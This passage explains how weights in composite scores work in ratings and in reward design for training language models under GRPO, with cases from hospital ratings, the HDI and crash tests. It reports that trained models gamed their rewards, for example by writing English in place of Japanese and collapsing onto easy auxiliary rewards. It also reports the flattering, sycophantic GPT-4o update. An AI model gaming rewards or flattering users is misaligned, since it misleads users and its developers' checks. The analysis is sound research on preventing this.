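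In Ball's main case, which is closer to a published rating, an intermediary combines the components into a score and other people decide how to use it. To reduce gaming, a rating agency in that position has to change the weights relative to each other, so that manipulable components make up a smaller share of the score. Halving all the weights wouldn't work, because patients would learn to treat a half-star difference as they had treated a full one.

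Both models assume that gaming produces nothing of value. If a higher weight on staffing leads some homes to hire more nurses, lowering the weight loses that benefit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model covers this kind of productive effort, whereas Frankel and Kartik's designer cares only about accuracy. A regulator usually wants both productive effort and accuracy. The discount also doesn't address mergers like UnitedHealth's, which changed whose results counted without inflating any component.

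For rubric rewards, the nearest equivalent would be to give less weight to criteria that the judge often credits by mistake. A developer could identify them by comparing the judge with a stronger panel on a sample of responses. In Frankel and Kartik's model, agents game in proportion to the weight, so lowering it immediately reduces gaming. But a policy keeps learning as long as some responses get more undeserved credit than others. In Li and colleagues' experiments, lower weights on the auxiliary reward often only delayed the collapse, so a lower weight that improves a yearly rating may not protect a long training run.

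## When the stated weights are not the real ones

A component on which people or responses hardly differ can't do much to separate them in a composite score, whatever its weight. So a designer who gives a manipulable component less weight is wrong to assume that the weight alone controls how much the component matters.

A component's share of the composite's variance measures this influence. For a weighted sum S = Σ wᵢxᵢ,

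share of component i = wᵢ Cov(xᵢ, S) / Var(S),

where Var(S) is the variance of the composite and Cov(xᵢ, S) is the covariance, which is positive if the component tends to be high when the composite is high. The shares add up to 1. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace the measure to research on psychological testing from 1968, which called it the effective weight.

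Suppose a composite score gives equal weight to two independent components with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05. The first could be a pass/fail check that half of all responses pass, and the second a readability score that nearly always falls between 0.75 and 0.95. Their variances are 0.25 and 0.0025, so the check accounts for 0.25 / 0.2525, or 99%, of the composite's variance, and readability accounts for 1%. Readability would need ten times the check's weight to have equal influence.

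Correlations between goals also affect their real weights. Suppose correctness and brevity have equal stated weights, standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.25, and a correlation of −0.8, because correct answers tend to be long. Brevity's share of the variance in the total score is then −33%. Short responses usually get lower totals, even though the formula awards points for brevity.

### Stated and actual importance in rankings

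Because effective weights can be negative, Paruolo and colleagues instead measure a component's importance as the average fraction of the composite's variance that would disappear if that component were held fixed. When the relationship between the component and the composite is linear, this fraction equals their squared correlation.

The paper's example is a dean who rates professors on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications have an importance of 78% and the others 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for the others, which must be a slip, since the importances of uncorrelated components add up to 100%.) The dean could standardize the three measures to give them equal variances. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has an importance of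 66%, compared with 23% for publications.

The same thing happens in published rankings. The table shows the 2008 world university ranking from the Times Higher Education Supplement. The last column rescales the importance figures to add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Component | Stated weight | Importance | Rescaled importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Survey of employers | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
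| Teachers per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Citations per teacher | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

The number of teachers per student, meant to represent teaching quality, counted for less than half its stated weight, and the employer survey counted for more than twice its stated weight.

Part of this gap arises because the measure of importance depends on the square of the weight. If the six components had been independent and equally spread, teachers per student would have had 16% of the importance and the employer survey 4%, so the employer survey's result is even more striking than the table suggests. A likely reason for it is that employers and academics favour many of the same universities.

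In the United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index, the stated weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% each for income and life expectancy. But the four components were so closely correlated that their importance was almost equal, ranging from 0.78 to 0.84.

A designer can't always correct this by choosing better weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would give each goal its intended importance in five indices. In four of them, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a university or country would lose points for improving on that goal. In the fifth, two goals that the designers considered equally important would need weights of 0.41 and 0.16.

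Paruolo and colleagues suggest that a university could also use these figures to decide what to improve. But they would be an odd guide for a manager who wants a higher total, because a university that raises its employer survey score gains only 10% of that improvement, however strongly the survey correlates with the total. For anyone who can read the formula, a component's stated weight and how hard it is to improve matter most. GRPO has no access to the formula and learns only from differences between responses, so when it trains a language model, the spread of a component matters directly.

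### Why GRPO follows the component that varies most

GRPO sums the components, then standardizes the total within a group of responses to one prompt to get the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, in large groups, the correlation between an independent component and the advantage is the component's standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two components with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05, the correlations are 0.995 and 0.0995, which square to the same 99% and 1% as before.

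A component's effective weight depends on how much its score varies among responses to the same prompt, so it changes from one problem to the next. Suppose correctness is 0 or 1, and an independent length score with the same stated weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 among the responses to each prompt.

| Correct responses in the group | Correctness's share | Length's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 14% |
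| 10% | 69% | 31% |
| 1% | 20% | 80% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

Halving the weight on length would raise correctness's share in the third row to about 50%, but wouldn't change the last row.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the case in that last row by training language models to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points, and correctly predicting the next observation earned a small extra reward. When every attempt in a group failed, dividing by the standard deviation scaled up the tiny differences in the prediction reward until they were as large as the differences between success and failure in other groups.

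Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward. The models ended with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%, so a tenfold change in weight made almost no difference. In the collapsed runs, the models settled into situations they could predict almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of training without the prediction reward.

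*AMDKernelVault* (2026) reports a similar problem in training models to write programs for graphics processors. Training collapsed when most responses in a group had nearly the same reward, and turning off the division fixed it.

Removing the division multiplies every advantage in a group by the same factor, so the components' shares within the group stay the same. Groups with small differences then have less effect on training. This helps when a minor component dominates only the groups where everything else is equal, but not when one component varies more than the others in nearly every group.

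### Standardizing each component first

MO-GRPO and GDPO address that second problem by changing the order of operations:

1. Score every response in the group on each component.
2. For each component, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Add the standardized components, with weights if some matter more than others.
4. In GDPO only, standardize the sums again across the whole training batch, so that adding components doesn't make the updates larger.

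The example below has four translations with scores for accuracy and readability. Readability varies over four times as much as accuracy.

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | GRPO advantage | MO-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | −1.21 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.60 | −0.73 | −0.36 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.21 | −0.12 |

GRPO ranks the translations by readability alone and most strongly reinforces D, the least accurate. MO-GRPO ranks C highest, which is fairly readable and loses less accuracy. Ichihara and colleagues prove that with K uncorrelated components, each component has a correlation of 1/√K with the MO-GRPO advantage, regardless of its original spread, or 0.71 each for two components.

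The MO-GRPO paper tested the method on real translations, using automatic scores for accuracy and readability. Training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO to translate English into Japanese raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing simple English instead. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. Training with MO-GRPO instead raised accuracy to 0.66 and readability to 0.69, and the judge preferred the trained model 68.8% of the time.

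In English-to-Chinese translation, 14.7% of the untrained model's outputs were not in Chinese. Training with GRPO raised this share to 68.7%, and training with GRPO without the division raised it to 70.7%, as expected if readability dominated within each group. Training with MO-GRPO lowered the share to 5.6%.

Standardizing within each group may not be the only remedy. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, ordinary GRPO produced only 1.2% non-Chinese output, and its win rate rose to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. They also prevented the gaming by dividing each component by a fixed standard deviation, measured on older translation data before training. They conclude that using a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. But the right scale differs between kinds of text, and they warn that a poorly matched scale can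 make training unstable.

Giving rewards equal influence can also leave a model almost unchanged. In another test, one reward was a learned score that favours long answers, and the other measured how closely an answer matched the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Llama's learned score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when the goals conflict, but a developer might reasonably have hoped that training would improve the model.

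Liu and colleagues had a different reason for developing GDPO. They wanted to stop GRPO from giving different combinations of rewards the same advantage. With GDPO, a response that satisfies both goals in the earlier two-response example gets an advantage of 1.41 instead of 0.71.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call external tools, such as a search function, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted responses, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted responses, so the fix that worked for Wang's models doesn't work everywhere.

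Results from other researchers are less consistent. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to train an image generator and improved both the images' faithfulness to the prompt and their appeal. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four coding models on seven rewards. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other for the three smaller models, and GDPO scored 1.6 points higher for the largest.

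Hu and colleagues' own method beat both at every size. It sums the components unchanged, then divides the sum by a number based on their correlations instead of their variances. This changes how much each group counts, but not each component's share within the group. Unequal shares may therefore not have been the main problem with this reward. Many of its components already agree, since a program that passes every test must also compile and run.

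### An easy component stays easy

Standardizing gives components equal influence on each update, but it doesn't make them equally easy to improve. When Liu and colleagues rewarded models for correct math answers and for keeping responses within 4,000 tokens, GDPO didn't prevent the early drop in correctness described above. With either method, models reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps. The table gives the final results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME.

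| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length credit only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length credit only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO recovered more than half of the accuracy that GRPO lost, but it beat the untrained model only when length credit also depended on correctness. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often responses exceeded the length limit. Once length credit depended on correctness, lowering the weight steadily increased how often they did, as a designer would expect.

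Standardizing each component before adding them up can increase the influence of a component that nearly every response already satisfies, because each failure counts more heavily when failures are rare. Suppose that four of eight responses are correct and seven are tidy, and that the one untidy response is correct. GRPO, which standardizes only the total, gives that response an advantage of −0.77, the same as a tidy wrong answer. If the components are standardized first, the untidy correct response gets −1.65 and the tidy wrong answers get −0.62.

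This is consistent with Li and colleagues' experiments, where models collapsed even when each reward was normalized separately. *What Broke & Why* also describes four attempts with versions of GDPO, none of which beat a reward that gave auxiliary credit only after a correct answer. One attempt crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the four results are weak evidence against GDPO itself. Yuan and colleagues try to solve the problem with adaptive weights, which shift toward the component that lags behind.

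### A new reward signal in GPT-4o

Adding a component reduces the influence of the existing ones, even if nobody changes their weights. Suppose a primary reward has a standard deviation of 0.3 among responses to a prompt, so a response 0.3 above average gets an advantage of 1. The developer then adds an independent reward with a standard deviation of 0.4, which raises the total's standard deviation to 0.5. If the same response is average on the new reward, its advantage falls to 0.6, and the primary reward's share of the variance falls from 100% to 36%. If the two rewards have a correlation of −0.5, the share falls to 23% instead.

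In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. In some cases memory made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

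OpenAI therefore didn't blame the thumbs ratings alone. It also didn't publish the rewards' weights or spreads, so the arithmetic above illustrates how dilution can happen but doesn't establish what happened with GPT-4o.

The checks before release missed the problem. The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Such trials measured thumbs ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use, so, much like the new reward, they could favor flattery because people may like a response that flatters them. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

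The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its use of feedback to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

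### What a designer can measure

A developer can estimate effective weights before training by sampling several responses to each prompt from the starting model and scoring each response separately on every component. The standard deviations, correlations and variance shares should be calculated among responses to the same prompt, because GRPO only uses differences among those responses. Response length, for example, may vary widely between easy and hard problems but very little among answers to one problem.

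These figures need to be updated regularly during training and reported separately for groups with no correct answer. Wang recommends tracking how much of the reward's spread comes from the auxiliary component, but did not record this in the experiments. A warning rule based on related measurements detected three collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

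It also helps to know how much room each component has left to improve. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* measures this by the fraction of the maximum reward that the model already earns. *JudgePanel* (2026) uses the average squared advantage after standardizing each component, which equals the fraction of groups where that component varies. These measures can differ widely. If 95% of responses have the right format, the first is 0.95, but the second is only about a third for groups of eight. In the groups where format varies, GDPO gives it as much influence as correctness.

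None of these figures would have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy unless OpenAI had also measured sycophancy. A developer who adds a reward for user approval needs a separate test for flattery, even if the test isn't part of the reward.

The measurements may also show that no sensible weights will give the components their intended influence. In that case, Paruolo and colleagues advise designers to report conflicting components separately, or to replace the weighted sum with a rule that limits how much a high score on one component can offset a low score on another.

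## Floors, caps and products that limit compensation

Designers who want to limit compensation usually replace the weighted sum with one of three rules. The geometric mean multiplies the n components and takes the nth root. The minimum uses only the lowest component. A gate gives no credit until a chosen component reaches a required level.

This example uses two profiles, (1, 1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), and a gate that averages all three components only if the third is at least 0.5. The last two columns of the table each change one component of the first profile by 0.01.

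| Rule | (1, 1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Gain from raising the weakest | Loss from lowering a strong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Geometric mean | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.0150 | 0.0016 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Gate | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Only the arithmetic mean scores the lopsided profile higher. Under the geometric mean, a small gain on the weak component raises the score about ten times as much as the same gain on a strong one, because the strong one is ten times higher. Under the gate, a small gain from 0.1 leaves the score at 0, but the score jumps to 0.83 when the weak component reaches 0.5.

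We can repeat the earlier example for each rule. A unit of effort still raises correctness by 0.1, format by 0.5 or brevity by 0.4, and the weights are still 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the optimizer now has only 4.5 units of effort.

| Rule | Effort on correctness | Correctness | Format | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, correctness at least 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
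| Weighted geometric mean | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Minimum | 3.1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Under the geometric mean, the optimizer divides its effort in proportion to the weights, so correctness gets 60% of the effort however slowly it improves. The floor guarantees a correctness score of only 0.25, because after that the optimizer goes back to the components that are easier to improve.

These differences appear only when components can take intermediate values. If every component is either 0 or 1, the geometric mean and the minimum both give 1 when all components are met and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues' model went back to guessing under this rule.

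### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010. The index combines scores for health, education and income, and UNDP wanted to stop good scores on some of these from fully offsetting a poor score on another.

Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the new formula put a very low value on longer lives in poor countries. The amount of yearly income per person that adds as much to the index as one more year of life expectancy is

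Y × ln(Y / Y_min) / (L − 20),

where Y is income per person, Y_min the income that scores zero, L life expectancy, and 20 the life expectancy that scores zero. Zimbabwe had an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47 in the 2010 report, and the zero point for income was $163. An extra year of life was therefore worth about 50 cents, compared with almost $9,000 in the richest country. An arithmetic mean on the same scales would have implied about $18 for Zimbabwe and $8,200 for the richest country. Under the new formula, a 1% rise in Zimbabwe's income would have made up for a fall of about three years in life expectancy.

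The geometric mean is meant to have this effect. Zimbabwe's income score was about 0.01, so anything that raised it became extremely valuable. But the score was that low partly because UNDP had set the zero point at the lowest income it had observed. UNDP later lowered the zero point to $100, which would have raised the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe to about $3.70. Ravallion argued that another formula could limit substitution without such extreme trade-offs.

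In *The HDI 2010*, Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi (2011) defended the change by arguing that the index measures people's capabilities and that its exchange rates are not valuations of life. That defence is reasonable if people only read the index, but a government trying to raise its score would still face those rates.

### A cap on unsafe hospitals

CMS instead kept the weighted average for its hospital star ratings and added a rule about safety. In comments on the proposal, AHA (2025), the association that represents American hospitals, says the rule was prompted by the July 2024 ratings, in which 14 hospitals had five stars despite safety scores in the lowest quarter.

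Since 2026, hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety can get no more than four stars. From 2027, they are due to lose one star instead, but their rating can't fall below one star. Both rules apply only to hospitals scored on at least three safety measures.

| Stars earned by the total | Stars under the 2026 cap | Stars under the 2027 cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
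| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

According to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*, the cap would have changed 14 of 2,847 ratings on 2024 data, and the cut would have changed 459. Both rules treat five-star hospitals the same way, so the cut's 445 additional changes all come from hospitals with two, three or four stars.

The cap affects few hospitals because a high total and a very low safety score rarely occur together. Safety already has a 22% weight in the total, and CMS found that hospitals with good safety scores tended to have higher ratings overall. The one-star cut doesn't require a high total, so it reaches about 16% of rated hospitals. It also leaves room for compensation, since a three-star hospital that loses a star for safety can win it back by doing better on patient experience.

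### The new threshold for safety

From 2027, a hospital just below the cutoff for the lowest quarter on safety will get one star fewer than a hospital just above it with the same total. This threshold makes safety work most valuable to hospitals close to it, while a hospital far below it gains only through safety's 22% weight in the total. The penalty can't lower the rating of a hospital that already has one star.

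Good results on one measure can also offset bad results on another within the safety score, which averages up to eight measures: six for infections, one for complications after hip and knee replacements, and one that combines several other complications. A hospital can get past the cutoff by working on whichever measure improves fastest.

The cutoff moves with other hospitals' results, so a quarter of them will always be below it. CMS acknowledges that a hospital could improve overall and still receive a lower rating. It defends the moving cutoff by noting that no safety measure is close to the level where nearly every hospital does well. A fixed standard would let every hospital avoid the penalty by improving, but CMS would have to justify the level and keep it up to date.

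AHA's strongest objection is about comparability. Hospitals report different safety measures, and the rule doesn't apply to those that report fewer than three. In the 2026 ratings, 844 of 3,203 hospitals (26%) were exempt for this reason. Hospitals generally can't choose to be exempt, because CMS decides which data they must submit and a measure is left out only when there are too few cases.

AHA also fears that being scored on more measures puts a hospital at greater risk. Scored hospitals do face more risk than exempt ones, but among scored hospitals, having more measures lowers the risk of a bad score by chance. Suppose safety scores reflected only chance, and each measure were independent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average of three measures would then have a standard deviation of 0.58, and an average of eight 0.35. If the line were at −0.3, a hospital with three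 measures would fall below it 30% of the time and a hospital with eight only 20%.

There is no evidence yet on how hospitals respond to the cap. CMS calculated the 2026 ratings from data it had published in October 2025, a month before it made the cap final, so hospitals had no time to react. CMS reports that the cap held 15 hospitals at four stars, close to the forecast. The number of one-star hospitals fell from 233 to 204, and TechTarget describes the new ratings as an overall improvement, but CMS had also added measures, and 350 hospitals were newly rated.

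Patients may not notice the cap either, because CMS's website shows the affected hospitals with four stars and doesn't indicate that safety limited their rating.

The 2027 rule could still change. CMS's July fact sheet, *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), mentions a proposal to emphasize safety in the star ratings but doesn't describe it. Health Policy Alternatives' detailed summary, *2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment and Ambulatory Surgical Center Payment Systems* (2026), doesn't list such a proposal in its contents.

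### Minimum scores for cars

Euro NCAP, a programme that crash-tests new cars for European buyers, sets minimums for every area it scores. It used to publish separate ratings for adult occupants, children and pedestrians, so a manufacturer could advertise five stars for adults on a car that was dangerous to pedestrians. In 2009 it introduced a single rating covering those areas and safety technology, such as seat-belt reminders. Each star level required a minimum score in every area. Euro NCAP reorganized the areas in 2026.

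In 2017 the Fiat Punto scored 51% for adults, 43% for children, 52% for pedestrians and 0% for safety technology, and it received no stars. Under a plain average, the first three scores would have made up for much of the last.

Evidence on how manufacturers responded is less clear. Strandroth and colleagues (2011) found that pedestrians in Swedish crashes had less severe injuries when the car had a medium pedestrian score than when it had a low one. The score therefore reflects injury severity in real crashes, but there were too few high-scoring cars to study. European law on pedestrian protection was also getting stricter in those years, so it is hard to attribute any improvement to the minimums.

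The Renault Zoe shows the risk of letting ratings last for years. It earned five stars in 2013 and none in 2021, partly because the tests had become tougher. But Euro NCAP also found that Renault had replaced a side airbag protecting the head and chest with one that protected only the chest. A minimum score can't catch that kind of change until the car is retested.

### A ceiling on each reward

Floors keep an optimizer from neglecting a component. Early work on language models focused more on the opposite problem, in which a policy pushes a component so high that the score stops reflecting quality. Wang and colleagues call this optimization amplification in their survey, because strong optimization turns small flaws in a reward into systematic exploitation. One remedy they list is bounding the reward.

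Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained a small model to write dialogue using two rewards, one for overlap with a reference reply and one for matching its intent. Beyond a certain score on each reward, further increases coincided with worse replies. These turning points depended partly on how the two rewards were correlated, so testing each reward alone could misidentify them. The researchers then trained the model to raise each reward to its turning point and no further, adjusting the weight on each reward during training.

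*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model and describes how to find the turning point. The developer trains policies on the reward without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, plots their quality according to a more trusted "gold" model, and repeats this several times. The developer then sets the ceiling at the most conservative turning point. This requires deliberately over-optimizing policies in several training runs, and a better measure of quality than the reward. It makes sense when that measure is too slow or expensive to use throughout training.

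### Adding logarithms

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, reduce the value of further gains gradually instead of stopping them at a fixed point. They start from reward models trained on human comparisons, where the difference between two responses' rewards gives the probability that people prefer one to the other. For each prompt they choose a reference response that is good enough. The probability that people prefer a new response to that reference is

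p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)),

where r is the new response's reward and r_ref the reference's. Training then uses ln p in place of r, and several rewards combine as

u = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ.

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so adding the log probabilities ranks responses by the product of their probabilities, as a geometric mean would. If the judgments are independent for a given prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good on every property.

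Suppose one response has a probability of 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another has 0.45 and 0.99. Each response's raw rewards, measured from the references, add up to 4.39, so the two tie. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response scores about 1.8 times as high. The transformation also removes most of the incentive to improve a property that already scores well. With a penalty of standard strength for moving away from the starting model, raising one property from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one.

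The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, with penalties of different strengths. Models trained on the transformed rewards did better than those trained on the raw sum at every distance from the starting model. The raw-sum models usually lost on one of the two goals, and they got worse as they moved further from the starting model.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of limiting compensation, since the transformation also helped with only one reward. One of the two evaluators was a larger model trained on the same human preferences as the reward models, so it could share some of their mistakes. This study and Moskovitz's predate the experiments with several rewards under GRPO. The logarithm has no lower limit, so under GRPO one very bad response could raise the group's standard deviation and shrink the differences among the rest.

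### Requirements that hold on average

More recent work sets minimums on the secondary goals and maximizes the primary one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies this approach. In its usual form, the problem is to maximize

E[R₀] − β × (distance from the starting model), subject to E[Rⱼ] ≥ bⱼ for every other goal j,

where R₀ is the primary reward, E stands for the average over prompts and responses, β sets the strength of the penalty, and bⱼ is the required minimum. The standard solution gives each requirement a weight λⱼ and updates it during training:

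λⱼ ← max(0, λⱼ + η(bⱼ − average Rⱼ)),

where η is a step size. If the requirement is 0.8, the current average is 0.5 and η is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.15. It keeps rising until the policy meets the requirement, then falls again if the policy exceeds it.

At any moment, the policy is still training on a weighted sum, R₀ + Σ λⱼRⱼ. The weights resemble Yuan and colleagues' adaptive ones, except that the designer sets a target for each goal. The weights and policy can also oscillate, with the weights repeatedly overshooting. The 2026 paper proves that its method makes the final policy converge, which is useful because a developer releases that policy and not an average of all the earlier ones, but the proof doesn't determine what bⱼ should be.

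A minimum on the average safety score also lets high scores on some prompts offset low scores on others. A policy that scores 1.0 for safety on half its prompts and 0.6 on the other half meets a requirement of 0.8. Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation, in which some answers are needlessly restrictive while others remain unsafe. They instead penalized violations on each prompt, and report safer models than those produced by the methods they compared it with. These studies concern helpfulness and safety, so they don't show whether a minimum on correctness would prevent the collapses that brevity and format rewards caused in mathematics.

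### Strict priority

A designer could also rank the components, so that the first determines the order and the others only break ties. When correctness is pass or fail, weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.2 on each of two other components already do this, because a right answer scores at least 0.6 and a wrong one at most 0.4. Yet Li and colleagues' models collapsed with weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, which put right answers even further ahead of wrong ones.

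The responses were in the right order, but in groups with no correct answer, GRPO could learn only from the tie-breaker. A priority order therefore protects correctness in training only if it leaves wrong answers tied, as their gate does.

Strict priority has another weakness when the first component is scored on a fine scale. A response with a safety score of 0.81 would beat one with 0.80 however useless it was, even if the judge's typical error were ten times that difference. Rounding the first component into a few levels would help, but each boundary would be a new threshold.

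### What the limits cost

A rule that requires every condition to hold at once gives a weak policy little to learn from. Suppose each condition holds half the time, independently of the others.

| Conditions that must all hold | Responses that earn credit | Groups of eight with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 66% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

A developer could start with a lenient rule and tighten it as the policy improves, but a policy that has learned the easy behaviour by then may not unlearn it.

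Graded scores avoid much of this problem because every improvement raises the score, with no threshold to reach first. This is probably part of the reason Ryu and colleagues' harmonic mean of precision and coverage succeeded. At a coverage of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1, a small gain in precision raises the harmonic mean 81 times as much as the same gain in coverage.

Such a steep incentive also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a response deserves 0.9 on three components but the judge scores one of them 0.1, the arithmetic mean falls from 0.90 to 0.63, the geometric mean to 0.43 and the minimum to 0.10. If a response must meet ten conditions and the judge independently makes a wrongful rejection on each one 10% of the time, a perfect response gets credit only 35% of the time. A component that can drag down the whole score by itself therefore needs a more reliable measure than one that is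 only added to it. The effect of these mistakes may also explain why Lv and colleagues got better results by reducing dependent credit gradually than by cancelling it.

Where to set a floor is partly a matter of values, and the people affected will dispute it. The AHA considers an overhaul unjustified because fewer than 1% of rated hospitals have both five stars and poor safety, and it points out that the 2027 cut would mostly affect hospitals in the middle. CMS answers that avoiding harm comes first and that the rule shouldn't be limited to a few extreme cases. More data on hospitals wouldn't settle how much good care in other areas should count when safety is poor.

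In training, developers make the same choice by setting a reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used a polite refusal as the reference. For helpfulness, they used the reward that only 15% of the starting model's responses exceeded. That reference stays fixed as the policy improves, so the reward for further progress shrinks as more responses pass it. A developer who wants the policy to keep improving has to raise the reference.

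## Formulas that are hidden, random or changing

A scorer can also hide the formula, draw it at random, or change it when gaming appears, whereas caps, floors and products all stay fixed while someone optimizes against them. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. In 2004, Bevan and Hood made a similar case for less predictable ratings of English hospitals.

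### A coin toss between two formulas

Ederer and colleagues extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of effort. In their version, an agent does two tasks and finds one easier, but the scorer doesn't know which. A unit of effort on the harder task is as burdensome to the agent as λ units on the easier one. The scorer wants both tasks done.

If the scorer publishes a formula with equal weights, the agent puts all its effort into the task it finds easier. Giving the harder task more weight would correct this, but the scorer doesn't know which task the agent finds harder. Letting the agent choose between two published formulas doesn't help either. The formula that would lead one type of agent to balance its effort gives extra weight to the task that the other type finds easier, so the other type would choose that formula and do only that task.

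Now suppose the scorer tosses a coin to decide which task counts, and the agent has to work before it knows the result. An agent that does eight units of one task and two of the other gets paid for either eight or two. With five of each, it gets paid for five whatever the coin shows. A risk-averse agent will give up some average pay to avoid the bad outcome, so it moves effort toward the task it would otherwise neglect. If it does some of both, the difference between its two efforts is

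ln λ / (rβ),

where r measures its risk aversion and β is the pay per unit of the task that counts. The table assumes that λ is 1.2 and β is 1.

| Risk aversion r | Effort on the cheaper task | Effort on the dearer task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

An agent with no risk aversion responds to the coin toss as it would to a published formula with equal weights. The scorer can reduce the agent's risk by giving the task that isn't chosen a smaller weight instead of none, but that weakens the agent's incentive to balance its effort between the tasks.

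### When hiding the weights pays

The agent won't take the job unless it is paid for bearing two risks. One is the toss that decides which task counts. The other is error in measuring the work, which partly cancels out when both tasks count but not when only one does. If the tasks are nearly equally hard for the agent and their measurement errors are independent, counting one task instead of both doubles the pay needed to cover measurement risk for the same total effort.

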